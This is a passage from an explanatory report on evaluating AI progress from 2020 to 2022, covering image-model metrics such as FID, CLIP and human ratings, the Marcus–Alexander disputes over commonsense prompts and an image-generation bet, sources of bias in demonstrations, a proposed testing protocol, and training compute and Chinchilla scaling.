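The first term is the gap between the two averages, and the second is the mismatch in variety. If Inception gave only one number per picture, the formula would reduce to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real photographs average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, a model whose pictures average 5 with a standard deviation of 1 gets an FID of 1. A model that averages 4.5 with the correct standard deviation gets 0.25. Too little variety can worsen a model's score more than a slightly wrong average.

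Researchers usually calculate FID on COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. They take 30,000 captions, generate a picture for each and compare these pictures with COCO's photographs. A score is zero-shot if the model was not trained on COCO's training set.

| Model | Year | Trained on COCO | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | 2021 | No | about 28 |
| XMC-GAN | 2021 | Yes | 9.3 |
| LAFITE | 2021 | Yes | 8.1 |
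| GLIDE | 2021 | No | 12.2 |
| Make-A-Scene | 2022 | Yes | 7.6 |
| DALL-E 2 | 2022 | No | 10.4 |
| Imagen | 2022 | No | 7.3 |
| Parti | 2022 | No | 7.2 |
| Parti, fine-tuned | 2022 | Yes | 3.2 |

DALL-E's FID is uncertain. The GLIDE and DALL-E 2 papers both give about 28, but Saharia and colleagues list 17.9, which would make the later improvement look much smaller. Differences in how researchers prepare the pictures might explain the gap, because DALL-E's score is sensitive to blur. Its FID was within two points of the best of three older models without blurring, but it led by about six points after Ramesh and colleagues slightly blurred both the real and generated pictures.

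The zero-shot scores also exaggerate how much the best score on COCO improved. Models trained on COCO had already reached 9.3 in 2021, so much of the fall from 28 to 7 was general models catching up with specialised ones. That was still a real advance, because a general model can also draw things that never appear in COCO.

Contamination seems to matter little here. About 21% of the COCO photographs used for testing were in DALL-E's training data, but leaving them out made no significant difference to its score. In a similar check by Nichol and colleagues, GLIDE's FID rose only from 12.2 to 12.9, and they thought the smaller set of photographs could explain most of the increase.

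#### Why a better FID can hide a bad answer

FID is computed from the images alone, without their captions. If someone shuffled Imagen's 30,000 pictures so that nearly all of them sat under the wrong captions, the FID would still be 7.27. A good score requires roughly the right mix of kitchens, beaches and giraffes, but it does not require each picture to match its caption.

FID is not a dependable measure of realism either. DF-GAN, an older model trained on COCO, has an FID of 21.4, better than the usual figure for DALL-E. Yet when Ramesh and colleagues had five people vote on each pair of pictures, DALL-E's won for realism 90% of the time. DALL-E had an advantage, because a separate model chose its best picture from many candidates, but the disagreement between FID and the voters is still striking.

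Guidance produces the same conflict. GLIDE got its best FID at a guidance scale of 1.5, but Nichol and colleagues used 3.0 for their main human comparisons after testing which settings raters liked. Stronger guidance makes individual pictures better but the whole set less varied. FID heavily penalises that loss of variety, but it doesn't matter to a person looking at one picture.

The CLIP score automatically measures how well pictures match captions, but a model can raise its score without matching captions better. Nichol and colleagues used CLIP to steer GLIDE as it generated pictures. This raised the CLIP score more than ordinary guidance did, but people thought the pictures made with ordinary guidance matched their captions better. CLIP is also poor at counting, so the score is unreliable for checking whether a picture shows three cats or four.

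### What human raters preferred

In the main human comparisons, raters judged separately which picture looked more realistic and which matched the caption better. The table shows how often they preferred the first model.

| Comparison | Realism | Match with caption |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E against DF-GAN | 90% | 93% |
| GLIDE against DALL-E | 87% | 69% |
| GLIDE, with DALL-E's blur, against DALL-E | 66% | 61% |
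| DALL-E 2 against GLIDE | 48.9% | 45.3% |

For the third row, Nichol and colleagues passed GLIDE's pictures through the same compression that blurs DALL-E's. GLIDE still won, but its win rate for realism fell from 87% to 66%, so a large part of people's preference for GLIDE came from its sharper detail. Its win rate for matching captions fell less, from 69% to 61%. DALL-E had an advantage in all these comparisons with GLIDE, because CLIP had picked the best of DALL-E's candidates.

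DALL-E 2 had a better FID than GLIDE (10.4 versus 12.2), but raters considered the two about equally realistic and slightly preferred GLIDE for matching captions. DALL-E 2's clear advantage was variety. Raters who compared grids of 16 pictures from each model judged DALL-E 2's more diverse 70.5% of the time. Variety is useful to someone looking for ideas, but the better FID did not mean that DALL-E 2 followed instructions better.

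Ordinary captions were almost too easy to be a useful test of Imagen. Raters saw 200 COCO captions, each with either the original photograph or Imagen's picture, and said whether the caption was accurate. With "yes" counted as 100 and "somewhat" as 50, the photographs scored 91.9 and Imagen 91.4. When raters had to choose which of two pictures looked more real, they picked Imagen's over the photograph 39.5% of the time, or 43.9% for scenes without people, where a perfect imitation would get 50%. The pictures were only 256 by 256 pixels, which probably hid some flaws.

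#### DrawBench and PartiPrompts

Saharia and colleagues built DrawBench because COCO captions no longer separated the models well. It has about 200 prompts in 11 categories, including colours, counting, positions, written text and unlikely scenes such as "A horse riding an astronaut". For each prompt, a rater sees eight random pictures from each of two models and chooses which set looks better and which fits the prompt better, or expresses no preference. Each category had 25 raters, for a total of 275.

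Raters clearly preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 for image quality in all 11 categories, and for matching the prompt in 7. Imagen beat GLIDE in 10 categories for quality and 8 for matching the prompt. Imagen was noticeably better than DALL-E 2 at giving objects the right colours and writing words on signs. Both models struggled with unlikely scenes.

DrawBench is a better test than COCO of how well models follow instructions, but its results call for some caution. The team that built the test also built Imagen, the winning model, and several of the categories came from known weaknesses of earlier systems. Google did not release Imagen, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison. Raters' preferences also show only which model did better. Raters should prefer a model that gets two of its eight pictures right to one that gets none, even though the first fails most of the time.

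Google's Parti team also wrote its own test, PartiPrompts, with more than 1,600 prompts, from single words to long descriptions. With so many prompts, a few lucky ones affect the results less, but comparing two models on the test still can't show how often either one gets a request right.

### Testing simple relations

To measure a success rate, people have to judge whether each picture matches its prompt. Conwell and Ullman (2022) did this for DALL-E 2 in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*. They chose 15 basic relations, eight of them physical, such as "in", "on" and "under", and seven involving an agent, such as "pushing" and "helping". For each relation, they made five prompts by randomly combining items from a short list of objects and agents, which produced prompts such as "a teacup under a cylinder" and "a monkey touching an iguana".

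The study used the first 18 pictures that DALL-E 2 produced for each of the 75 prompts, 1,350 in all. Each of 169 online participants saw ten sets of 18 and selected every picture that matched its prompt. On average, participants accepted 22.2% of the pictures (95% confidence interval 18.3% to 26.6%). The rate was 16.9% for physical relations and 28.4% for relations involving an agent. Some of that difference may reflect generous interpretation, since two robots standing close together could pass for one robot helping another.

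The variation between prompts is more informative than the average. Participants accepted 87% of the pictures for "a child touching a bowl" but only 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana", though the relation is the same. Conwell and Ullman also found that DALL-E 2 easily drew a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. They concluded that its successes probably came from seeing many similar pictures, and that it had not learned what "in" and "on" mean in general. The missing ability, called compositionality, is correctly representing how the parts of a description relate to each other.

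An experiment about relations needs some odd combinations, because familiar ones can't distinguish a model that understands the relation from one that has seen the scene before. But hardly anyone asks for a box on a knife, which is a good reason not to treat 22% on random combinations as DALL-E 2's success rate for ordinary users.

A model with this low success rate can still satisfy many users. If each picture had an independent 22% chance of being right, someone who generated ten would get at least one good picture about 92% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because successes cluster on certain prompts. Still, a user who can pick the best of ten will have a much better impression of the model than someone who needs every picture to be right.

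In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) gave the model 14 deliberately difficult prompts and judged ten pictures for each. At least one picture was fully correct for 5 of the prompts, but no prompt produced ten correct pictures. None of the pictures was right for a prompt that specified how to arrange a red ball, a blue pyramid, a car and a toaster. For a prompt describing an old man talking to his parents, DALL-E 2 never drew two people older than him.

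The test can't give a reliable failure rate because it was small and the people who judged the pictures had chosen the prompts to expose weaknesses. Repeated runs also varied a lot. A prompt for a couple caught in the rain without umbrellas gave six correct pictures out of ten, a version asking for an oil painting gave five, and a nearly identical attempt gave two. The test does show clearly where the model tended to succeed. Marcus and colleagues called the visual quality "stunning" and found that the model almost always included all the objects when a prompt named only two or three. It also followed instructions about style and viewpoint. Its main difficulty was giving each object the right properties and arranging the objects correctly.

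The same difficulty appeared in models that only matched pictures with text. In Winoground, a 2022 test, a model must match two pictures with two captions that contain the same words in a different order. Marcus and colleagues report that none of the leading models, including CLIP, did significantly better than chance. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) describes another fault, in which DALL-E 2 could use one word in a prompt for more than one thing in the picture. The examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common this was.

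### Which faults remain

Later models have fixed much of this. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) tested DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, by repeating Conwell and Ullman's experiment. The researchers used the same 75 prompts, with small wording changes in 25, and told the system not to rewrite them before drawing. DALL-E 3 did considerably better than DALL-E 2, but complicated scenes with many objects and several relations remained difficult.

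Garbled text was one of the most obvious faults of image models in 2022. DALL-E 2 could not reliably produce a sign that said "deep learning", possibly because it processed captions as tokens that do not show how words are spelled. *SenseNova-U1* (2026), a paper on a newer image model, reports scores for two 2025 systems on a test with a maximum of 1. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 0.86 for rendering text and 0.85 for matching the prompt, and Alibaba's Qwen-Image scored 0.89 and 0.88. Researchers now test whether models can render long passages and several blocks of text in one picture, which would have been pointless with DALL-E 2.

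The same two models scored only 0.35 and 0.31 for reasoning, which suggests that they still have trouble when a prompt requires them to work out what to draw. This is weak evidence, because a test can score each category differently, and 0.35 may not mean that 35% of the pictures were right.

Some models still make errors when a prompt asks for an unusual relation between objects. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) shows that Stable Diffusion 3, a 2024 model, drew a pigeon and some packages without tying the packages to the pigeon's back. The model also put a candle in an open jar when the prompt asked for a sealed one. The paper proposes a remedy for such errors, so its examples are not a random sample, and newer models may do better. But the errors closely resemble those of 2022, because every object is present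 but the relation between them is missing.

### Realism and following instructions

Generated images became much more realistic from 2021 to 2022. DALL-E's pictures were blurry, but 16 months later raters sometimes mistook Imagen's for photographs. The evidence for this improvement comes from human judgments and doesn't depend on FID.

Models improved less evenly at following instructions. They became very good at including the right objects and matching ordinary captions, and Imagen's language model brought further gains in colours and written words. But DALL-E 2 was slightly worse than GLIDE at matching captions, despite its better FID, and it failed to depict most of the simple relations that Conwell and Ullman tested. Nobody ran that experiment on every model of the period, so we can't say exactly how much the understanding of relations improved before the end of 2022. The strongest evidence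 that it improved comes from later models.

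## Judging progress from demonstrations, failure lists and bets

Most people who had an opinion about these models in 2022 had formed it from a handful of examples. Enthusiasts posted impressive answers and sceptics posted silly ones, and occasionally someone retried the sceptics' prompts on a newer model. A single example can show that a model can do something, or that it sometimes gets it wrong, but it gives almost no idea of how often either happens.

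The best-documented dispute of this sort is between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. It includes two lists of failed prompts, several reruns of those prompts, and a bet on image models that Alexander won in 2025 after wrongly claiming victory in 2022. Both men were largely right about what newer models would do and disagreed mostly about what the improvements meant.

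### The prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed

The first list appeared in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, Marcus gave GPT-2 the start of a passage and printed what it wrote next. He praised its fluency, and found it astonishing that a program with no database of countries would follow "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek". But GPT-2 also wrote that two trophies and one more made five, and that four plates with one cookie on each held 24 cookies. When Marcus replaced Athens with five less famous places, GPT-2 gave the expected language only for Figueres in Spain. For Mykonos, it gave Creole. He concluded that the model's knowledge was "superficial and unreliable", and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

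In August 2020 Marcus wrote a second list with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) printed six failures. In one, a thirsty person with a cold drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer with stained suit trousers decides to wear an expensive bathing suit to court, and a bailiff simply escorts the lawyer to the courtroom. Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3 makes these mistakes because it learns which words go together and nothing about the things the words refer to.

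*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists 157 tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague ran the prompts for them. They published the full log separately, which few people who post impressive answers do. They rightly call the totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They threw out the prompts it handled sensibly and didn't count them. GPT-3 was bad at this sort of question if they threw out ten prompts, but rather good if they threw out a thousand.

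The log also shows that GPT-3 succeeded at another setting on at least two of the six prompts whose failures were printed. The colleague ran most prompts twice, once with GPT-3 always choosing the most probable next token and once with some randomness. In the magazine, GPT-3 tries to get a dining table through a narrow doorway by sawing the door in half. At the other setting it took the table apart, and Marcus and Davis marked that as correct.

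### Alexander's rerun

In June 2022 Alexander, in *My Bet*, tried nine of the GPT-2 prompts and all six of the printed GPT-3 prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. He scored the first group between five and seven out of nine, depending on strictness, and the second 4.5 out of six. The model now answered three for the trophies and four for the cookies, and it completed the juice prompt by having the person take a cautious sip to see how it tasted.

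Several of the marks depended on what Alexander considered a good answer. The new model still continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Marcus had counted this as an error because most people in Trenton, New Jersey, speak English. Alexander replied that Americans don't tell each other they are fluent in English, so anyone who mentions their fluency probably means another language. That is a fair account of what people write, which is what GPT-3 was trained to predict. The answer is wrong only if the reader takes the sentence as a quiz question, and when Alexander rephrased it to sound like one, the model wrote "English".

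Alexander was also unsure about the lawyer prompt, and gave the new model half a mark. Its answer was that a bathing suit would not normally be appropriate in court, followed by suggestions for explaining it to the judge. Davis and Marcus tried the prompt themselves and got an almost identical answer, except that it included the point that a court might relax its dress code in hot weather. They marked it as a failure.

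Alexander marked only one of the six answers as plainly wrong. It was the answer to the oldest problem, which Marcus and Davis had taken from a 1972 doctoral thesis. In the problem, Penny advises a friend not to buy Jack a top because he already has one, and the model has to say what Jack will do with another. The new GPT-3 wrote, "He will like a bottom." The intended answer is that Jack will make the friend take the top back.

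In a second post, Alexander reported that he had asked a five-year-old the same 15 questions. The child scored 11 (73%) and GPT-3 scored 9.5 (63%). One child is a poor human baseline, but neither of Marcus's lists included any human score, and without one it is hard to judge how bad a mistake is.

### Retesting all the prompts

Alexander retested only prompts that the old model had got wrong, so he could find improvements but not regressions. To correct this, Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, ran 80 prompts from the 2020 log on the new model, including those the old model had got right. The new GPT-3 succeeded on 50%, compared with 45% for the old one.

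Some answers had got worse. Asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, GPT-3 gave the correct answer, seven, in 2020 but wrote "5" in 2022. A prompt from the log of tests describes a photograph showing both Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, and Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928. At one setting, the old model said the picture was a fake, while the new one dated it to 1928 or later. On Alexander's six prompts, Davis and Marcus counted three successes, one flawed answer and two failures.

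Testing every prompt was the right correction, but the small gain they found is also uncertain. If we treat the tests as independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from about 9 points worse to 18 points better. The marking may also have become stricter. In 2020, Davis and Marcus did not penalise GPT-3 for repeating the prompt, since repetition does not show a lack of understanding, but in 2022 they marked an answer that only repeated the prompt as flawed. They also passed a 2020 answer in which the speaker stirs lemonade with a paper napkin, the napkin disintegrates, and "I had to use my fingers to get the sugar off my hands". In 2022 they failed one in which the napkin fell apart and got all over the speaker's shirt, though it is hard to see why that answer is less sensible.

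Their comments suggest a larger improvement than the score does. They found that the new model was much less likely to give bizarre answers or wander off the subject, and that its mistakes were subtler. The score counts only successes and failures, so it doesn't reflect a change from an absurd mistake to a mild one.

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a reader of Alexander's blog gave it all 15 prompts and judged every answer correct. The reader had first asked for concise answers, which probably helped, because some of the earlier failures began well and then rambled into nonsense. The prompts had also been online for up to three years, so GPT-4 might have seen them in training. Marcus and Davis had explained the right answers in their article, and Alexander had printed correct completions with ticks beside them. This exposure could have helped GPT-4, although some people doubted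 it because the web pages mostly showed GPT-3's wrong answers. GPT-4 did just as well when the reader reworded a couple of the prompts, which is reassuring but limited evidence that it wasn't repeating memorized answers. In the same discussion, someone found that GPT-4 could not reliably name the third word of a sentence.

### What each side's argument establishes

Marcus answered Alexander within days. In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, he accepted that the chance of a right answer on any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But his claim was about the types of problem behind the examples, such as reasoning about physical objects or keeping track of who is where. He argued that newer models had fixed some examples but still had the general weakness, and that new failures were easy to find. When Davis asked when a cow that died yesterday will be alive again, and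 added "Let's think step by step", GPT-3's answer was nine months, because a new cow takes nine months to be born.

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find lots of failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access to it. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. He had claimed only that the next model or two would fix most of the specific failures on any published list, and he had said that this did not prove Marcus wrong. As a comparison, he used ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that worked by matching keywords, because someone could fix every fault critics found in it without making it intelligent.

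So the two predictions are compatible, and both came true with GPT-4. Alexander showed that a list of failures is a poor guide to what the next model will be unable to do. This counts against Marcus's conclusion of January 2020, because models with the same basic design as GPT-2 later solved the problems that he had taken as a reason to try a different approach. But we can't infer from Alexander's argument how reliable the new model is on problems that nobody has listed.

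Marcus establishes that a model can pass known examples and still be unreliable, which matters greatly to anyone who wants to use one for medical advice. But how easily people can find failures is a weak standard for judging progress. Someone who tries 200 prompts in a day will find about four failures if the model is wrong 2% of the time, and about a hundred if it is wrong half the time. Four failures are enough for an embarrassing article, and it might look much the same as an article about the worse model.

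Marcus also treats right and wrong answers unequally. If getting the cookies wrong is evidence that a model doesn't understand plates and cookies, then getting them right should be at least some evidence that it does. His best reply is that newer models may have seen the published answers, which is a good reason to distrust a rerun of the same prompts but not to dismiss correct answers to new ones. Neither man had systematically tested models on new prompts in 2022, so the exchange could not settle which of them was right about understanding.

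### The image bet

Alexander's rerun was part of an argument about image generation. He had written that DALL-E 2's trouble with complicated scenes would probably go away within months. A commenter called Vitor thought this was naive, arguing that the models had no internal picture of the world and that truly solving the problem might be as hard as building human-level AI. They agreed to bet $100 on it.

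On 1 June 2025 they would give five prompts to the best image model available and generate ten pictures for each. Each prompt asked for a particular style and contained a detail that a model could easily attach to the wrong thing. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts each produced at least one picture that was correct in every detail. If they disagreed about the pictures, Gwern, the believer in larger models, would decide.

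| Scene | DALL-E 2, June 2022 (Alexander) | Imagen, September 2022 (Alexander) | Same Imagen pictures (Surge AI) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Surge AI) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 (Alexander and Gwern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder, key in its mouth | No | No | No | No, 0 of 10 | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, 9 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
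| Digital art: child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | No | Yes | Raters split evenly | No, 0 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick | No | No | No | No, 0 of 10 | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball | No | Yes | No | Yes, 2 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts passed | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Three months after making the bet, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed three prompts. He had replaced the people in the prompts with robots because Google did not let Imagen draw people. Parti passed two prompts, and Stable Diffusion passed none. Alexander accepted a robot in a little hat as an attempt at a farmer, arguing that asking for a robot had made the farmer harder to draw.

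Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on the best llama because some thought the thing at its rear was a globe. None thought the robot was a farmer. Surge AI ruled that one of the five prompts had succeeded, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

Surge AI repeated the test in January 2024 with five raters. DALL-E 3 passed two prompts. Midjourney, another image generator, produced no acceptable pictures in 50 attempts. People on prediction markets had put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62%, and some of them were furious. At the end of 2024, Alexander thought Google's Imagen 3 had passed three prompts, but he could not reach Surge AI to confirm it, so he let the bet run.

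On the day of the deadline, a reader generated pictures with ChatGPT 4o. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander counted five successes out of five, all on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Gwern had to be generous to call the basketball red, because the whole picture had a yellow tint, but Alexander would have won even if that picture had failed.

Five correct first tries are much stronger evidence than the bet required. DALL-E 3 had produced 11 acceptable pictures in 50, or 22%. If a model gets five out of five, its success rate on these prompts is at least about 48%, based on the usual 95% interval. The only independent raters to give a verdict by the end of 2022 had passed one prompt out of five, so most of the improvement that won the bet came after the period that people were calling staggering.

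Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet, but not Alexander's later claim that AI had "mastered" compositionality. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus pointed out that the five prompts were a narrow test of a broad ability and had been public for three years. He then asked 4o for a line of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He found half a dozen such failures in under an hour, and predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

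Marcus was right that Alexander's claim went beyond the bet. Alexander himself had reported a failure on a prompt that combined a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline and a raven with a key. But Marcus also found 4o markedly better than DALL-E 2, and the prompts that defeated it were more complicated. DALL-E 2 often could not put a cup on a spoon, while Marcus made 4o fail by listing five unusual characters in a fixed order. Nobody recorded, under the same rules every year, how complicated a prompt had to be before a model failed it, though that would have been a useful measure of progress.

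### How demonstrations mislead

**Chosen samples** can bias the verdict in either direction, depending on who chooses them. *The Economist* published an interview with GPT-2 in December 2019, and Marcus reports that for every answer it printed, there were four that were less coherent or less funny. Davis (2022), by contrast, describes the results in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and mentions leaving out about ten correct answers to one story. Few people disclose their selection this frankly, and the usual sign of the problem is a post that gives examples but not the number of attempts.

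Best-of-ten scoring makes a model look better than its typical attempt. Under the rules of the bet, DALL-E 3's two good pictures of the farmer counted as much as its nine good pictures of the cat. Parti's third success came on the eleventh picture, so a limit of eleven would have given it three passes out of five by Alexander's count.

**Leading prompts** specify what sort of answer the model should give, and usually raise its score. In a post called *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, someone told GPT-3 that it was Stephen Hawking, a very smart man who answers questions clearly and correctly even when they are silly. GPT-3 then got Marcus's old examples right. In a case from Marcus and Davis, GPT-3 correctly called the grape juice harmless after a long introduction about dangerous mixtures and a choice between "dangerous" and "safe", though random guessing would be right half the time. A bare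 prompt can instead understate the model's ability. Nothing in the prompt indicated that a story about a lawyer in a bathing suit was a test of common sense and not the opening of a comedy.

**Rewording after a failure** raises the score because only the failed prompts are retried. One of Marcus's prompts is about someone who leaves their keys in a pub and goes home. On Alexander's first attempt, the model put the keys in a purse. On his second, they were gone by morning, and on his third, worded as a direct question, they were on the table in the bar. He kept the original mark, which was fair, but readers may well remember the third answer. Marcus and Davis had objected to this practice in 2020 because a user can't know in advance which wording will work. Also rewording the prompts that the model answered correctly would show how many of those answers were equally fragile.

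Judges who know which model made a picture tend to see what they hope or expect to see. Alexander gave Imagen three passes and DALL-E 2 none. When Surge AI showed 20 raters both models' pictures without saying which was which, they preferred Imagen's on three prompts and DALL-E's on two, including the farmer prompt, which Alexander had awarded to Imagen. Raters can also read too much into a picture once they know what it is supposed to show. When Surge AI asked some people to guess the prompts from the pictures, nobody mentioned lipstick, a farmer or a cathedral. This test is very strict, because people leave things out when they describe a picture. Nobody mentioned the factory in the successful cat picture either.

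Published examples favour the newest model, because they may be in its training data. An article in Communications of the ACM notes that psychologists can reuse a standard test because three-year-olds have not read the papers about it, but a language model may have been trained on those papers. Some people also suspected OpenAI of fixing embarrassing answers by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) reports that a question about a meaningless correlation, which had once produced varied nonsense, now produced the same sensible reply every time. That could be a targeted fix, but Davis and Marcus found that the newer GPT-3 varied less in general. Alexander tried a similar example alongside each of his prompts and saw no sign of cheating, though he gave no scores for the similar examples. If a model does much better on the published wording than on fresh versions, contamination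 of its training data is the likely reason.

### What 4.5 out of six can show

Suppose first that Alexander's six prompts had been a random sample of everyday reasoning problems. The standard formula does not allow half marks, so we can try both four and five correct answers. With four, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 22% to 96%, and with five, from 36% to over 99%. A model that usually fails and one that almost always succeeds could both get this score.

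The sample wasn't random, though. Marcus and Davis printed those six because GPT-3 had failed them, so the old model starts at zero by design. Yet it had answered at least two of the six correctly at its other setting. Let us say that the old model had a one in three chance on each prompt every time somebody ran it. A rerun on exactly the same model would then average two out of six, and would look like progress. The chance of getting at least four right would be

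(60 + 12 + 1) / 729 ≈ 10%

where the three numbers are the ways of getting exactly four, five and six right, weighted by their chances. So luck could explain Alexander's result, but a real improvement is the better explanation. The score does show that these problems were not beyond the reach of a model like GPT-3. It can't show how much better the new model was at reasoning in general, or whether it had got worse at anything.

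### A protocol for testing with prompts

1. Write down the claim and the result that would count against it before running anything. "It understands the world" is no use. "It answers at least 70% of everyday reasoning questions correctly" is.
2. Choose the types of problem first, then write the same number of prompts for each. Don't drop or keep a prompt because of how some model did on it, and don't publish any until the test is over.
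3. Write several fresh variants of each prompt with different objects, names and numbers. Four plates with one cookie each might become seven boxes with two pens each. If old published prompts are included, report them separately.
4. Run the old and new models on every prompt with the same settings. Take a fixed number of samples, such as five, and keep them all.
5. Give the answers to at least three raters who have no stake in the result, in random order and without the models' names. Decide beforehand what earns half a mark, and report how often the raters disagree.
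6. Put the same questions to a group of people, and mix their answers in with the models' for marking.
7. Report the share of all samples that were correct, with a 95% interval. Five samples from one prompt are not five independent tests, so calculate the interval from the variation between prompts. Give the share of prompts with at least one correct sample as a separate figure.

The number of prompts needed depends on the size of the change. A tester who uses separate prompts for each model needs about 1,600 per model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 50%, but only about 60 per model for a rise from 45% to 70%. Using the same prompts for both models usually reduces these numbers. Davis and Marcus's 80 prompts could therefore have revealed a dramatic improvement like the one Alexander's score suggested, but they were far too few to measure the five-point gain that Davis and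 Marcus reported.

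## Setting the gains against computing power and against other years

PaLM took about eight times as much computation to train as GPT-3 had two years earlier. Part of the improvement between 2020 and 2022 therefore came from more computing power, and the rest came from better methods. Nobody can separate the two exactly, but a few comparisons from the period come close. It is harder to say whether progress was faster in these years than in others, because few tests cover enough time. On the best index available, progress was probably faster after early 2024 than before, but the index includes too few models from 2020 to 2022 to rank those years with confidence.

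### How much computation the models took

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the training compute of several large models from these years. OpenAI did not disclose a figure for GPT-4, so the table uses a rough outside estimate. GPT-2 has no official figure either, but OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, close to GPT-2's 1.5 billion, which gives some idea of how big the step to the full GPT-3 was.

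| Model | First reported | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, small version | May 2020 | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 1/130 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 5.6 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | about 65 |

From GPT-3 to PaLM, the largest amount of training compute in the table doubled about every eight months, slightly slower than usual. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training compute has doubled roughly every six months since deep learning began, which would have meant a 14-fold rise over the same 23 months. The paper describes a sharp jump around 2018 and 2019, followed by a return to the earlier growth rate. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the doubling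 time is between five and six months, close to the long-run trend. So developers did not increase training compute unusually fast after GPT-3.

Some scores rose much more than the extra compute would suggest. The full version of GPT-3 took about 14 times the compute of the 13-billion-parameter version and scored about 18 points higher on MMLU, rising from near guessing level to 43.9%. Chinchilla took only 1.8 times the compute of the full GPT-3 and scored another 24 points higher. MMLU is a single test, and DeepMind's training text may have suited the exam questions better, but less than a doubling of compute probably doesn't explain most of that rise.

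### Chinchilla and Gopher

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra compute into model size. They thought a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers therefore trained most large models of the next two years on about 300 billion tokens, whatever the model's size.

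To check this advice, the DeepMind team behind *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error L to its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can fully predict what someone will write next. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little text. A, B, α and β are constants that the team estimated from the models. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, doubling the size of the model at a fixed budget means halving the text. The budget is best split when moving a little compute between size and text, in either direction, would not reduce the error.

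The team concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should roughly triple. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it on a schedule during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models and taken some measurements partway through, before the rate had come down. This made training on less text look less effective than it is, and distorted the estimated trade-off between model size and text.

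DeepMind then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, and it trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion, or 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and Gopher at only one or two tokens per parameter.

Besides its lead on MMLU, Chinchilla beat Gopher by 10.7 points on a set of 62 BIG-bench tasks, doing worse on only four. It gained almost 11 points on reading questions from school exams, but nothing on one test of physical common sense. Perhaps the most surprising result was on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions on which larger models had tended to do worse. With ten examples in the prompt, Gopher scored 43.7% and Chinchilla 66.7%, though neither had been trained on human preferences. Predicting text better can evidently make a model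 more truthful on such questions, at least when the improvement comes from more text rather than more parameters.

The comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla is close to a controlled experiment, but DeepMind also changed the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, the way text is split into tokens and the mix of sources. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include test questions. The extra text also means that the two models used different resources overall, even though they used the same compute. DeepMind had only these two large models to compare.

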